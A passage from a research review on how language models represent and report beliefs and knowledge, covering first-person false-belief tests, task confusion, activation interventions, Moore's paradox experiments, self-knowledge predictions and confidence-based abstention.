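| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
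| Drop from true to false beliefs, first person ("I believe") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, third person ("Mary believes") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models judged facts better than older ones and rarely made mistakes about a third person's false beliefs, but they were still poor at acknowledging a user's own. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that newer models correctly recognized 95% of false beliefs in the third person but 62.6% in the first. In the first person, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

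James Zou, the senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user says she believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth instead of answering "10%". Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to.

But the third-person results make it unlikely that models are generally unable to represent false beliefs. A model that couldn't separate what someone believes from what is true should fail with Mary too. DeepSeek R1's score is also too low for simple confusion. Guessing among the three options ("yes", "no" and "undeterminable") would get a third of the answers right, but DeepSeek R1 scores 14.4% on false beliefs and over 90% on true ones. It seems to be systematically answering a different question.

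Some of the other failures are weaker evidence. When the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan takes such drops to suggest superficial pattern matching. But "really" makes the question about whether the belief is sincere or firm, which saying only "I believe it" doesn't settle, so a model that answered "undeterminable" might have understood the word well.

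The study also found that models had a poor grasp of factivity, the rule that whatever someone knows is true. Some questions had nested claims, such as "James knows that Mary knows that X", where applying the rule twice gives X. Even models that answered correctly reasoned inconsistently, sometimes using the rule and sometimes dismissing what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. When a prompt said that someone knew something false, models seldom pointed out the contradiction and usually just checked or rejected the false claim. This is weak evidence, because a model can be right to reject the claim without explaining that nobody can know a falsehood. The inconsistent reasoning is better evidence, since factivity holds in every such sentence.

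### Answering a different question

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, argue that models can acknowledge false beliefs but misinterpret the question. They gave ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families the first-person belief task from KaBLE, expanding its wording from "believe" to 18 expressions, including "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident". The prompts had the form "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", and the expected answer was always "yes".

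The gap between the models' accuracy on true and false claims depended heavily on the expression. It was 50 percentage points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain" and 28 for "believe". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, meaning the models did better on false claims. Stated confidence mattered only at the top of the scale. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually more than 90%, when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

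The expected answer is doubtful for "vaguely remember", because "remember" is factive too. If X is false, the user can't remember that X, so "no" is a defensible answer. But factivity can't explain the whole pattern, because the gap was almost as large for "am certain", and a person can be certain of something false.

Nguyen and Salim call the underlying problem "task confusion", meaning that the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. They had another model classify samples of the reasoning, and 42.9% consisted mainly of fact-checking. On false claims, these samples led to the expected answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Something in the prompt could have caused both the fact-checking and the errors, so they also appended instructions about fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

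| Expression | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy for every expression and forbidding it raised accuracy, which is good evidence that fact-checking causes many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that the models understood the question when fact-checking was forbidden. Since "yes" was always the expected answer, an instruction that made them say "yes" more often would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for the word "yes". They leave to future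 work questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The result for "seriously doubt" suggests a slightly different confusion from the one the paper describes. If the models had simply answered whether X was true, they would have said "yes" to true claims and "no" to false ones, and the gap would have been positive for this expression too. The negative gap makes more sense if the models judged whether the user was right. They would then say "no" when the user wrongly doubted a true claim and "yes" when the user rightly doubted a false one. Forbidding fact-checking narrowed the gap from −14.7 points to −2.5.

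Ordinary conversation may explain why the confusion mainly affects first-person statements. Someone who says "I believe the capital is Sydney" is usually making a tentative statement about the capital, and the helpful response is to correct it, whereas "Mary believes the capital is Sydney" is more often a statement about Mary. People also rarely ask others to tell them what they themselves believe, so a model trained on human conversations may take "Do I believe that?" as a request for feedback. The confusion is still an error when the question is explicit, and it could matter in therapy or tutoring, where the therapist or tutor first has to establish what the other person thinks.

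### Turning attention away from the claim

Nguyen and Salim also measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that fell on the claim X, averaged over all layers. On false claims, this share was higher when the model answered incorrectly. The difference was significant in nine of the ten models and remained significant after they corrected for the length of the claim.

To test whether the attention caused the errors, they reduced it while the model wrote its answer. Attention weights come from scores *s*, which the model exponentiates and rescales so that the weights sum to 1. Nguyen and Salim added a negative constant α to the score of every token in the claim:

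$$\text{weight of a claim token} \propto e^{s+\alpha}, \qquad \text{weight of any other token} \propto e^{s}$$

With α = −2, the factor is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. A claim that would have received 40% of the attention then gets about 8%.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the same model was asked whether the claims were true, its accuracy on false claims fell only from 83% to 80%, so the intervention hadn't just made it say "yes" to everything. In Qwen 3.5 9B, average accuracy on the belief task rose by only about one point, which could be chance, and the other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. Attention to the claim therefore seems to cause some of the errors in one model, but the experiment doesn't show that this is how task confusion works in general.

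### "Thinks" as a hint

KaBLE states the belief outright, whereas psychologists' false-belief tasks require readers to infer it from what a character saw. For example, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while John is away. He should still think the book is in the box.

Trott and colleagues gave 192 such passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. In their main analysis, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations as the next word. After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The most accurate model, OLMo 2 13B, was right 74.5% of the time, the average model 56.4%, and people 82.7%. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

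The passages ended with a statement of belief, as in "John thinks the book is in the", or with an action, as in "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models chose the original location more often after "thinks", even when John had seen the move. In people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of this answer by about 2.8, which was near the middle of the range for the models. But whether John had seen the move affected people's answers far more than any model's.

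Trott and colleagues suggest that models can learn the association between "thinks" and falsehood from text, because people often write "X thinks that *p*" when *p* is uncertain or false. Working out what John saw requires keeping track of the situation, which may be harder to learn from such patterns. But the comparison doesn't isolate factivity, because "thinks" and "looks for" differ in several ways, and the original experiment wasn't designed to test Chemla's proposal. A better comparison would include "John knows the book is in the", where the model should favour the book's actual location.

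### Choosing between "know", "believe" and "doubt"

Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, had models complete statements with "know", "believe" or "doubt". The correct verb depended on whether the statement reported a fact or a belief and on how strong the evidence was. The statements were based on 30 stories in which one character moves an object without another noticing. Each story had eight statements, four about past or present facts and four about the characters' beliefs.

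Li and colleagues tested eight models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right 36% to 57% of the time, and the four with 70 or 72 billion were right 61% to 73% of the time. No model chose all eight verbs correctly for more than 5.6% of the stories. All four families did much better on facts than on beliefs.

The models had less trouble with modal words than with attitude verbs. In a separate experiment, a toy was in one of three boxes, and the story ruled out either one or two of them. The models had to choose between "must" (or "have to") and "may" (or "might"). Qwen2.5 72B was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the attitude verbs, partly because it had two answers to choose from instead of three. The models were more accurate when only one box was left, which made "must" correct, than when two were left,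 which made "may" correct.

A model that generally preferred "know" would do well on statements of fact and badly on statements of belief, even if it didn't distinguish the two verbs. The advantage on facts therefore doesn't necessarily show that models understand "know" better than "believe". Li and colleagues also didn't test people on these stories, so it isn't certain that English speakers would always choose the expected verb. When a story makes it obvious what a character thinks, "know" can be a natural word for that too.

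### Belief and reality in the activations

A model may represent belief and reality separately even if it uses words badly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on a model's attention heads to predict whether a claim was true according to a character and according to an all-knowing observer. The probes' accuracy varied across models and tasks, and was generally higher for the observer's view.

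Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, intervened on activations to find out how models keep a character's belief apart from reality. They used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 with about 7 billion parameters, because smaller models often couldn't reliably infer a character's belief from what she had seen.

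Their method searches for a small subspace of the activations that controls the answer. Let *h* be the activations for one prompt, *h*′ those for a prompt with different colours, and *P* the projection onto the subspace. The experimenters replace *h* with

$$h + P(h' - h)$$

which swaps only the part of the activations that lies in the subspace. If the model then answers with the colour from the other prompt, the subspace controls the colour.

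Researchers found a subspace that controlled which colour the model attributed to Anna. Swapping this subspace also changed its answer about the real colour, with 89% to 95% of the full effect. So the subspace, which they call a value slot, holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. The model largely used the same slot for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs it had to infer from what Anna saw. In models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its full effect on the other.

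A second mechanism at the position of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, distinguishes belief from reality. Swapping in this part of the activations from another prompt can make the model treat a question about Anna as a question about reality. The model then answers "red", the real colour in its own prompt, and not the colour from the other prompt. Belief and reality have separate routers, and swapping the wrong one has little effect.

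The experiments covered few sentence patterns. A search for effective subspaces can also find ones the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues compared their results with random subspaces and checked that removing the routers affected the model's ordinary answers. They take no position on whether any of these states are the model's own beliefs.

Their results suggest a mechanism for task confusion. A model could have both the user's belief and the facts available, but select the facts when the user asks about her belief. This is still a conjecture, because Steele and colleagues studied named characters, while Nguyen and Salim studied users who say "I". One could test it by swapping the routers on KaBLE questions. If the belief router made a model acknowledge a user's false belief without changing its answers about what is true, the problem would be that the model selects the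 wrong information.

### Reading verdicts from hidden states

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, tested whether a model reacts to a user's false belief before it answers. They applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.5-4B. This method estimates which words the activations at a middle layer make the model likely to write. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of supporting words (such as "true" and "correct"), refuting words (such as "false" and "myth") and hedges (such as "maybe" and "depends").

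With 20 prompts of each kind, they first seemed to have found three effects:

1. When a weaker source denied what an authoritative source had said, refutation words became thousands of times more probable than in plain factual sentences.
2. When a user stated a false belief, hedges were far more probable than refutation words at every layer.
3. The refutation words became less probable towards the last layer, as if the model had formed a verdict and then suppressed it.

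But the prompts also differed in grammar. "The claim that X is" is likely to be followed by a word like "false", while "The answer to whether X is" is likely to be followed by "depends". Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matched sentences. When the two sources agreed, refutation words were also hundreds of times more probable than in plain factual sentences. Hedges were as probable for true beliefs as for false ones. When the model could continue writing, it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it hadn't suppressed anything. According to the paper's introduction, two findings failed, but in its results none of the three held up as first stated.

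What survived was a comparison between the two kinds of verdict. With *F* as the total probability of refutation words and *T* as that of support words, they calculated:

$$\text{balance} = \log_{10} F - \log_{10} T$$

If *F* is 0.03 and *T* is 0.001, the balance is about 1.5. The balance stays the same if grammar makes both kinds of word more probable by the same factor. At layers 23 to 26, it averaged between 1.4 and 1.7 when the sources conflicted, and about −1.6 when they agreed. It was also 0.6 to 1.0 higher for users' false beliefs than for their true ones at every layer.

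The first difference doesn't show that the model detects truth. The disputed claims were all true, but the model leaned towards "false" because the last source mentioned had denied them. The second difference is more relevant to KaBLE, since it suggests the model registers that a user's belief is false even when the prompt asks for an answer based on that belief. But the false beliefs were common myths, and texts that mention them often contain words such as "myth" and "false", so the model may just have learned to associate the myths with those words. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues tested only one small model and didn't intervene on its activations.

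A model's judgments of truth can also shift with the context. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements about invented things, such as nonexistent cities, before a question about a real fact. Across 21 models, this often made a model stop accepting more than half of the true statements it had accepted before. Statements from well-known fiction generally had less effect. So when a model checks a user's belief against the facts, the result may depend partly on the rest of the conversation.

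### Knowing as opposed to believing

None of these experiments on hidden states compared "knows" with "believes". Steele and colleagues separated what Anna believes from what is real, but when Anna knows that the cup is red, her belief matches reality. The balance that Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues measured separated true beliefs from false ones, but all those prompts used "I believe".

A test for factivity could use pairs such as "Anna knows that the cup is blue" and "Anna believes that the cup is blue", each followed by "In fact the cup is". The model should give "blue" a higher probability in the "knows" prompt. An experimenter could then copy the activations at the verb from one prompt into the other. If this changed the model's predictions about the cup but not its predictions about Anna, those activations would represent the difference between the verbs. "Anna is certain that the cup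 is blue" would be a useful control, because it expresses at least as much confidence as "knows" but doesn't imply that the cup is blue.

Passing that test would show that a model treats "know" as factive, but knowledge also requires the right kind of support. A test of that would keep Anna's belief true and vary only how she came to hold it. In one version of the story she sees that the box is empty, and in another she makes a lucky guess. A model that represents knowledge rather than just true belief should have different activations for the two versions, and the difference should affect whether it writes that Anna knows the box is empty or only that she believes it.

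## What it takes for a model to say "I believe", "I know" or "I don't know"

A model that writes "Anna believes that the box is empty" is describing somebody else's belief. When it writes "I know that the capital is Canberra", or just "The capital is Canberra", we can ask whether the model meets the conditions for saying so. Philosophers ask the same about people and have proposed several norms of assertion, which are rules about the state a speaker must be in to properly present something as true.

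### Norms of assertion and Moore's paradox

According to the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defended in 2000, people should assert only what they know. A common argument for it is that someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets shouldn't say "My ticket lost" before she hears the result, even though she is almost certainly right. The norm explains why, since she doesn't yet know that it lost. But the norm can seem too strict. Anna left before Ben put the key in the box. If she says that the box is empty, she breaks the norm, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong. Defenders of the norm reply that she broke it but can't be blamed.

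The belief norm requires only that speakers believe what they assert, so it permits Anna's statement. A justification norm, such as the one Jennifer Lackey uses, requires that the claim be reasonable for speakers to believe and that they assert it partly for that reason, but they need not believe it.

These norms help to explain Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, because it often rains without the speaker believing it. Someone else could say the same thing about her, and she could say it about herself in the past tense, but she can't sensibly assert it about herself now. By the belief norm, she may assert the first half only if she believes that it is raining, and the second half denies that she does. The knowledge norm gives the same result, because knowing something involves believing it. The knowledge norm also explains why she can't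 sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't know that it is". The belief norm doesn't directly explain this, because a person can believe that it is raining and also believe that she doesn't know it.

Under a justification norm, such Moorean sentences are sometimes acceptable. Suppose Robin has read the inspection results for a glass skywalk and seen many people cross it safely, but can't stop feeling that it will break. She could say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", because her evidence supports the claim that it is safe and she is right about her own doubts.

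### Moorean sentences in language models

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of the paradox in language models. They started from 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings to each: "but I don't believe that" (Moorean), "but that's okay" (coherent) or "but it isn't" (contradictory). They told the models that Robin had sincerely said the whole sentence and asked whether what she said made sense. The twelve models were Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families.

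Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, then Moorean ones, then contradictions. People rank them in the same order. With reasoning switched on, Qwen and Haiku rejected the Moorean sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

The models had done more than memorise that a certain string of words is bad. Rewording the Moorean sentences made them no more acceptable in any family. But when Robin was reading the statement aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment, so that she wasn't asserting what she read, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin hadn't read out the first half, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

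Zheng and colleagues compared several situations to find out which norm the models expect speakers to follow. For four of them, the table shows whether Robin may say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." The skywalk is actually safe in the first three.

| Robin's situation | If only truth matters | Justification norm | Belief norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has evidence that it is safe and believes it | no | no | no |
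| She has no evidence and no view | yes | no | no |
| She has evidence that it is safe but believes it isn't | yes | yes | no |
| It is unsafe, she believes so, and she is reading "It is safe" aloud | no | yes | yes |

For twelve such situations, each model rated how likely Robin was to call the statement true, call it false, say she didn't know, or say the Moorean sentence. The ratings of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fitted the belief norm best, while those of the K2 models with reasoning fitted the belief and justification norms equally well. In the third situation, nearly all the models rated it fairly likely that Robin would say the skywalk was not safe, against her own evidence. Qwen3.5 4B, for example, gave this answer 64% of its total rating on average, and the Moorean sentence 8%.

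But these ratings predict what Robin would say, which may differ from what it is proper for her to say. Someone who believes a skywalk is unsafe will probably say so whichever norm is correct. Zheng and colleagues didn't include the knowledge norm in the comparison. Under that norm, Robin shouldn't say that the skywalk is unsafe, because this is false and so she can't know it, but the norm's defenders would still expect her to say it. So the results show that these models predict people will say what they believe, not that the models treat belief as sufficient for a proper assertion.

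### Do the models reason about the speaker?

Zheng and colleagues also claim that the models don't reach their verdicts by reasoning about the speaker. They compared the models with an ideal listener, who works out a speaker's situation from what she says:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here *P*(*s*) is the prior probability of situation *s*, *S*(*u* | *s*) is the probability that a speaker in that situation says *u*, and *L*(*s* | *u*) is the probability of *s* after the listener hears *u*. If a speaker would never say the Moorean sentence in some situation, a listener who hears it should rule that situation out.

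In separate prompts, the models rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. They often still treated a situation as possible when, by their own earlier ratings, she would not have said the Moorean sentence in it. This happened in 27% to 58% of such situations with reasoning, depending on the model family, and in 2% to 34% without it.

This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study treated every probability below a cut-off as "would not say", and the cut-off ranged from 0.04 to 0.15 depending on the model. Suppose a model gives the Moorean sentence a probability of 0.03 in the skywalk case and 0.001 in each of the other eleven situations. If all twelve are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears the sentence should give the skywalk case a probability of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.011) ≈ 0.73. A model that does this follows the formula exactly, but the study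 would count a mismatch.

The models' written reasoning gives the claim some support. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. When the sentence came without a context, models cited a rule and rejected the sentence in 70% of all traces, and they never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert. But Zheng and colleagues counted "sincere assertion implies belief" as such a rule. A model that applies this rule to Robin is reasoning about the speaker, much as philosophers do when they explain the paradox. The traces suggest that models rely on textbook knowledge of the paradox, but that knowledge can include the requirement that speakers believe what they sincerely assert.

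All of this concerns how models interpret Robin's statements. Philosophers dispute whether a model can itself assert anything. If norms of assertion apply to models, a model that lacks the state those norms require should hold back or say "I don't know". To do that reliably, it needs some way of detecting that it lacks the state.

### Predicting one's own knowledge

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 2/3. They added an extra output for the prediction and fine-tuned the whole model along with it.

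The 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. After training on trivia alone, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on a story-completion task, and its predictions were often poorly calibrated on new kinds of questions. The predictions also changed with information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

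Despite its name, P(IK) measures expected success rather than knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

The predictions might also reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. One model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other got right. The second model's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only the first got right. The predictions therefore partly reflected the particular model, but the differences of about 0.06 are small.

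Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such model-specific information in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations for the question or another model's. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

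On factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activations did. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the deeper layers, as expected if it came from retrieving facts from memory.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage. The probes were trained on all questions, and on most of them a sign that the other model will succeed also suggests that the target model will. On the selected questions, exactly one of the two models is right, so the same sign suggests that the target model will fail. But even an exaggerated advantage can appear only if the activations contain information about a particular model's success, so the result is still evidence that such information exists for factual questions.

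### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues identified one source of such information. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of a few directions, or features, from a very large set. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan".

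These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, including one about a famous player. When the researchers removed this feature's direction from the model's weights, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These interventions were drastic, because the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, but the researchers used random features of the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

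The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which makes facts about the name harder to retrieve. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. "Australia" is a familiar name, so this mechanism would probably give no warning before a model answered "Sydney".

A different feature, found in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, is more closely related to words about not knowing. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something wasn't yet known, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation, and it made words for unknown things more probable. The model may therefore use related representations for what people don't know and for questions it is likely to get wrong. The researchers didn't test whether this feature causes it to write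 "I don't know".

### Does low confidence cause a model to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues studied abstaining in four phases, mainly with GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate prompt, the models rated their confidence in words.

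The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, which the models were to choose if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained in this way 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain about ten times as strongly as the question's general difficulty, wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. But confidence alone gave a pseudo-*R*² of only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect fit, so its decisions must also have depended heavily on other influences or chance.

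In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma with the difference between its average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. It abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% as large as the activations, which made this intervention much weaker than the one with the name features.

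Steering changed how often Gemma abstained, but it is less clear that it did so by changing confidence. The researchers selected the 50 questions using the difference between the probability of the best answer and that of the fifth option, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured the shift by the same difference. Because Gemma always chose its most probable option, it abstained whenever the fifth option was more probable than the best answer, so this measure of confidence nearly determines the outcome it is supposed to explain. A vector from the first phase, when there was no fifth option, would allow a cleaner test.

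The fourth phase told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more often, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the threshold. If *c* is that confidence in percent, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of roughly

$$T_{50} \approx 1.80c - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold *T* equaled its confidence *c*. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly ever abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. A model can thus have a usable confidence signal but fail to act on it under some wordings of the instruction.

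In all four models, the confidence ratings in words also helped predict abstention, even after controlling for answer probabilities, although the ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with Kumaran's later evidence that such ratings partly reflect a readiness to stand by an answer.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found weaker effects in a game that offered models no option to say they didn't know. A model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen, and the goal was to maximize the team's right answers. A model that detects its own uncertainty should pass the questions it is likely to get wrong to the teammate. After controlling for features such as topic and question length, the correlation between a model's success on a question and its choice to answer it was never above 0.3.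 When the spread of the model's answer probabilities was used instead of its success, the correlation reached almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but few showed the ability on all four sets of questions. Some hardly ever passed a question even to a teammate that had always been right, which may be a habit from training.

### Abstaining and describing

A low confidence signal could cause a model to write "I don't know" without the words describing that signal, just as a kettle switches itself off when the water boils without reporting the temperature. The model may just have learned to refuse when the signal is low. Some models in Ackerman's study declined to answer and gave their own ignorance as the reason, but he did not count this as evidence of introspection.

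If "I don't know" describes an internal signal, changing that signal should also change the model's answers to direct questions about its knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering with the name features shifted its answers only slightly. Yet strengthening the unknown-name feature had made the model refuse almost everything. In this small model, the features seem to control refusals much more than statements about what it knows.

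A model can answer such a question correctly without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to be separate from the one for retrieving facts about it. A model could then say that it knows a player because the name is familiar, without checking whether it can retrieve his birthplace.

A stricter test is whether a model has privileged access to its own state, a way of learning about it that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice in themselves but have to infer in others. If a model has this kind of access to its knowledge, its statements should match its own internal measurements better than they match those of other models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found no such advantage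 in 2025 when they compared models' judgments about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences.

That study concerned knowledge of language, and the result could differ for facts, where Ashuach and colleagues found model-specific information. But they extracted the information with probes, which doesn't show that models use it when they write "I know". One could test this by asking several models whether they know the answer to each question, then comparing them only on questions where one model is right and another is wrong. If a model's "yes" predicted its own success better than the other model's "yes" did, its statements would contain information about its own knowledge that the other model's statements don't.

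Even then, "I know that the capital is Canberra" could not be only a report of the model's state, because "know" is factive, meaning that only true things can be known. If a model has beliefs and always answers "Sydney", then "I believe it's Sydney" may correctly report its state, but "I know it's Sydney" is false whatever its activations. The belief norm allows this model to state that Sydney is the capital, while the knowledge norm does not, even though the model may have no internal sign of its mistake. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a model that abstained whenever this signal was low would still often assert things it doesn't know.
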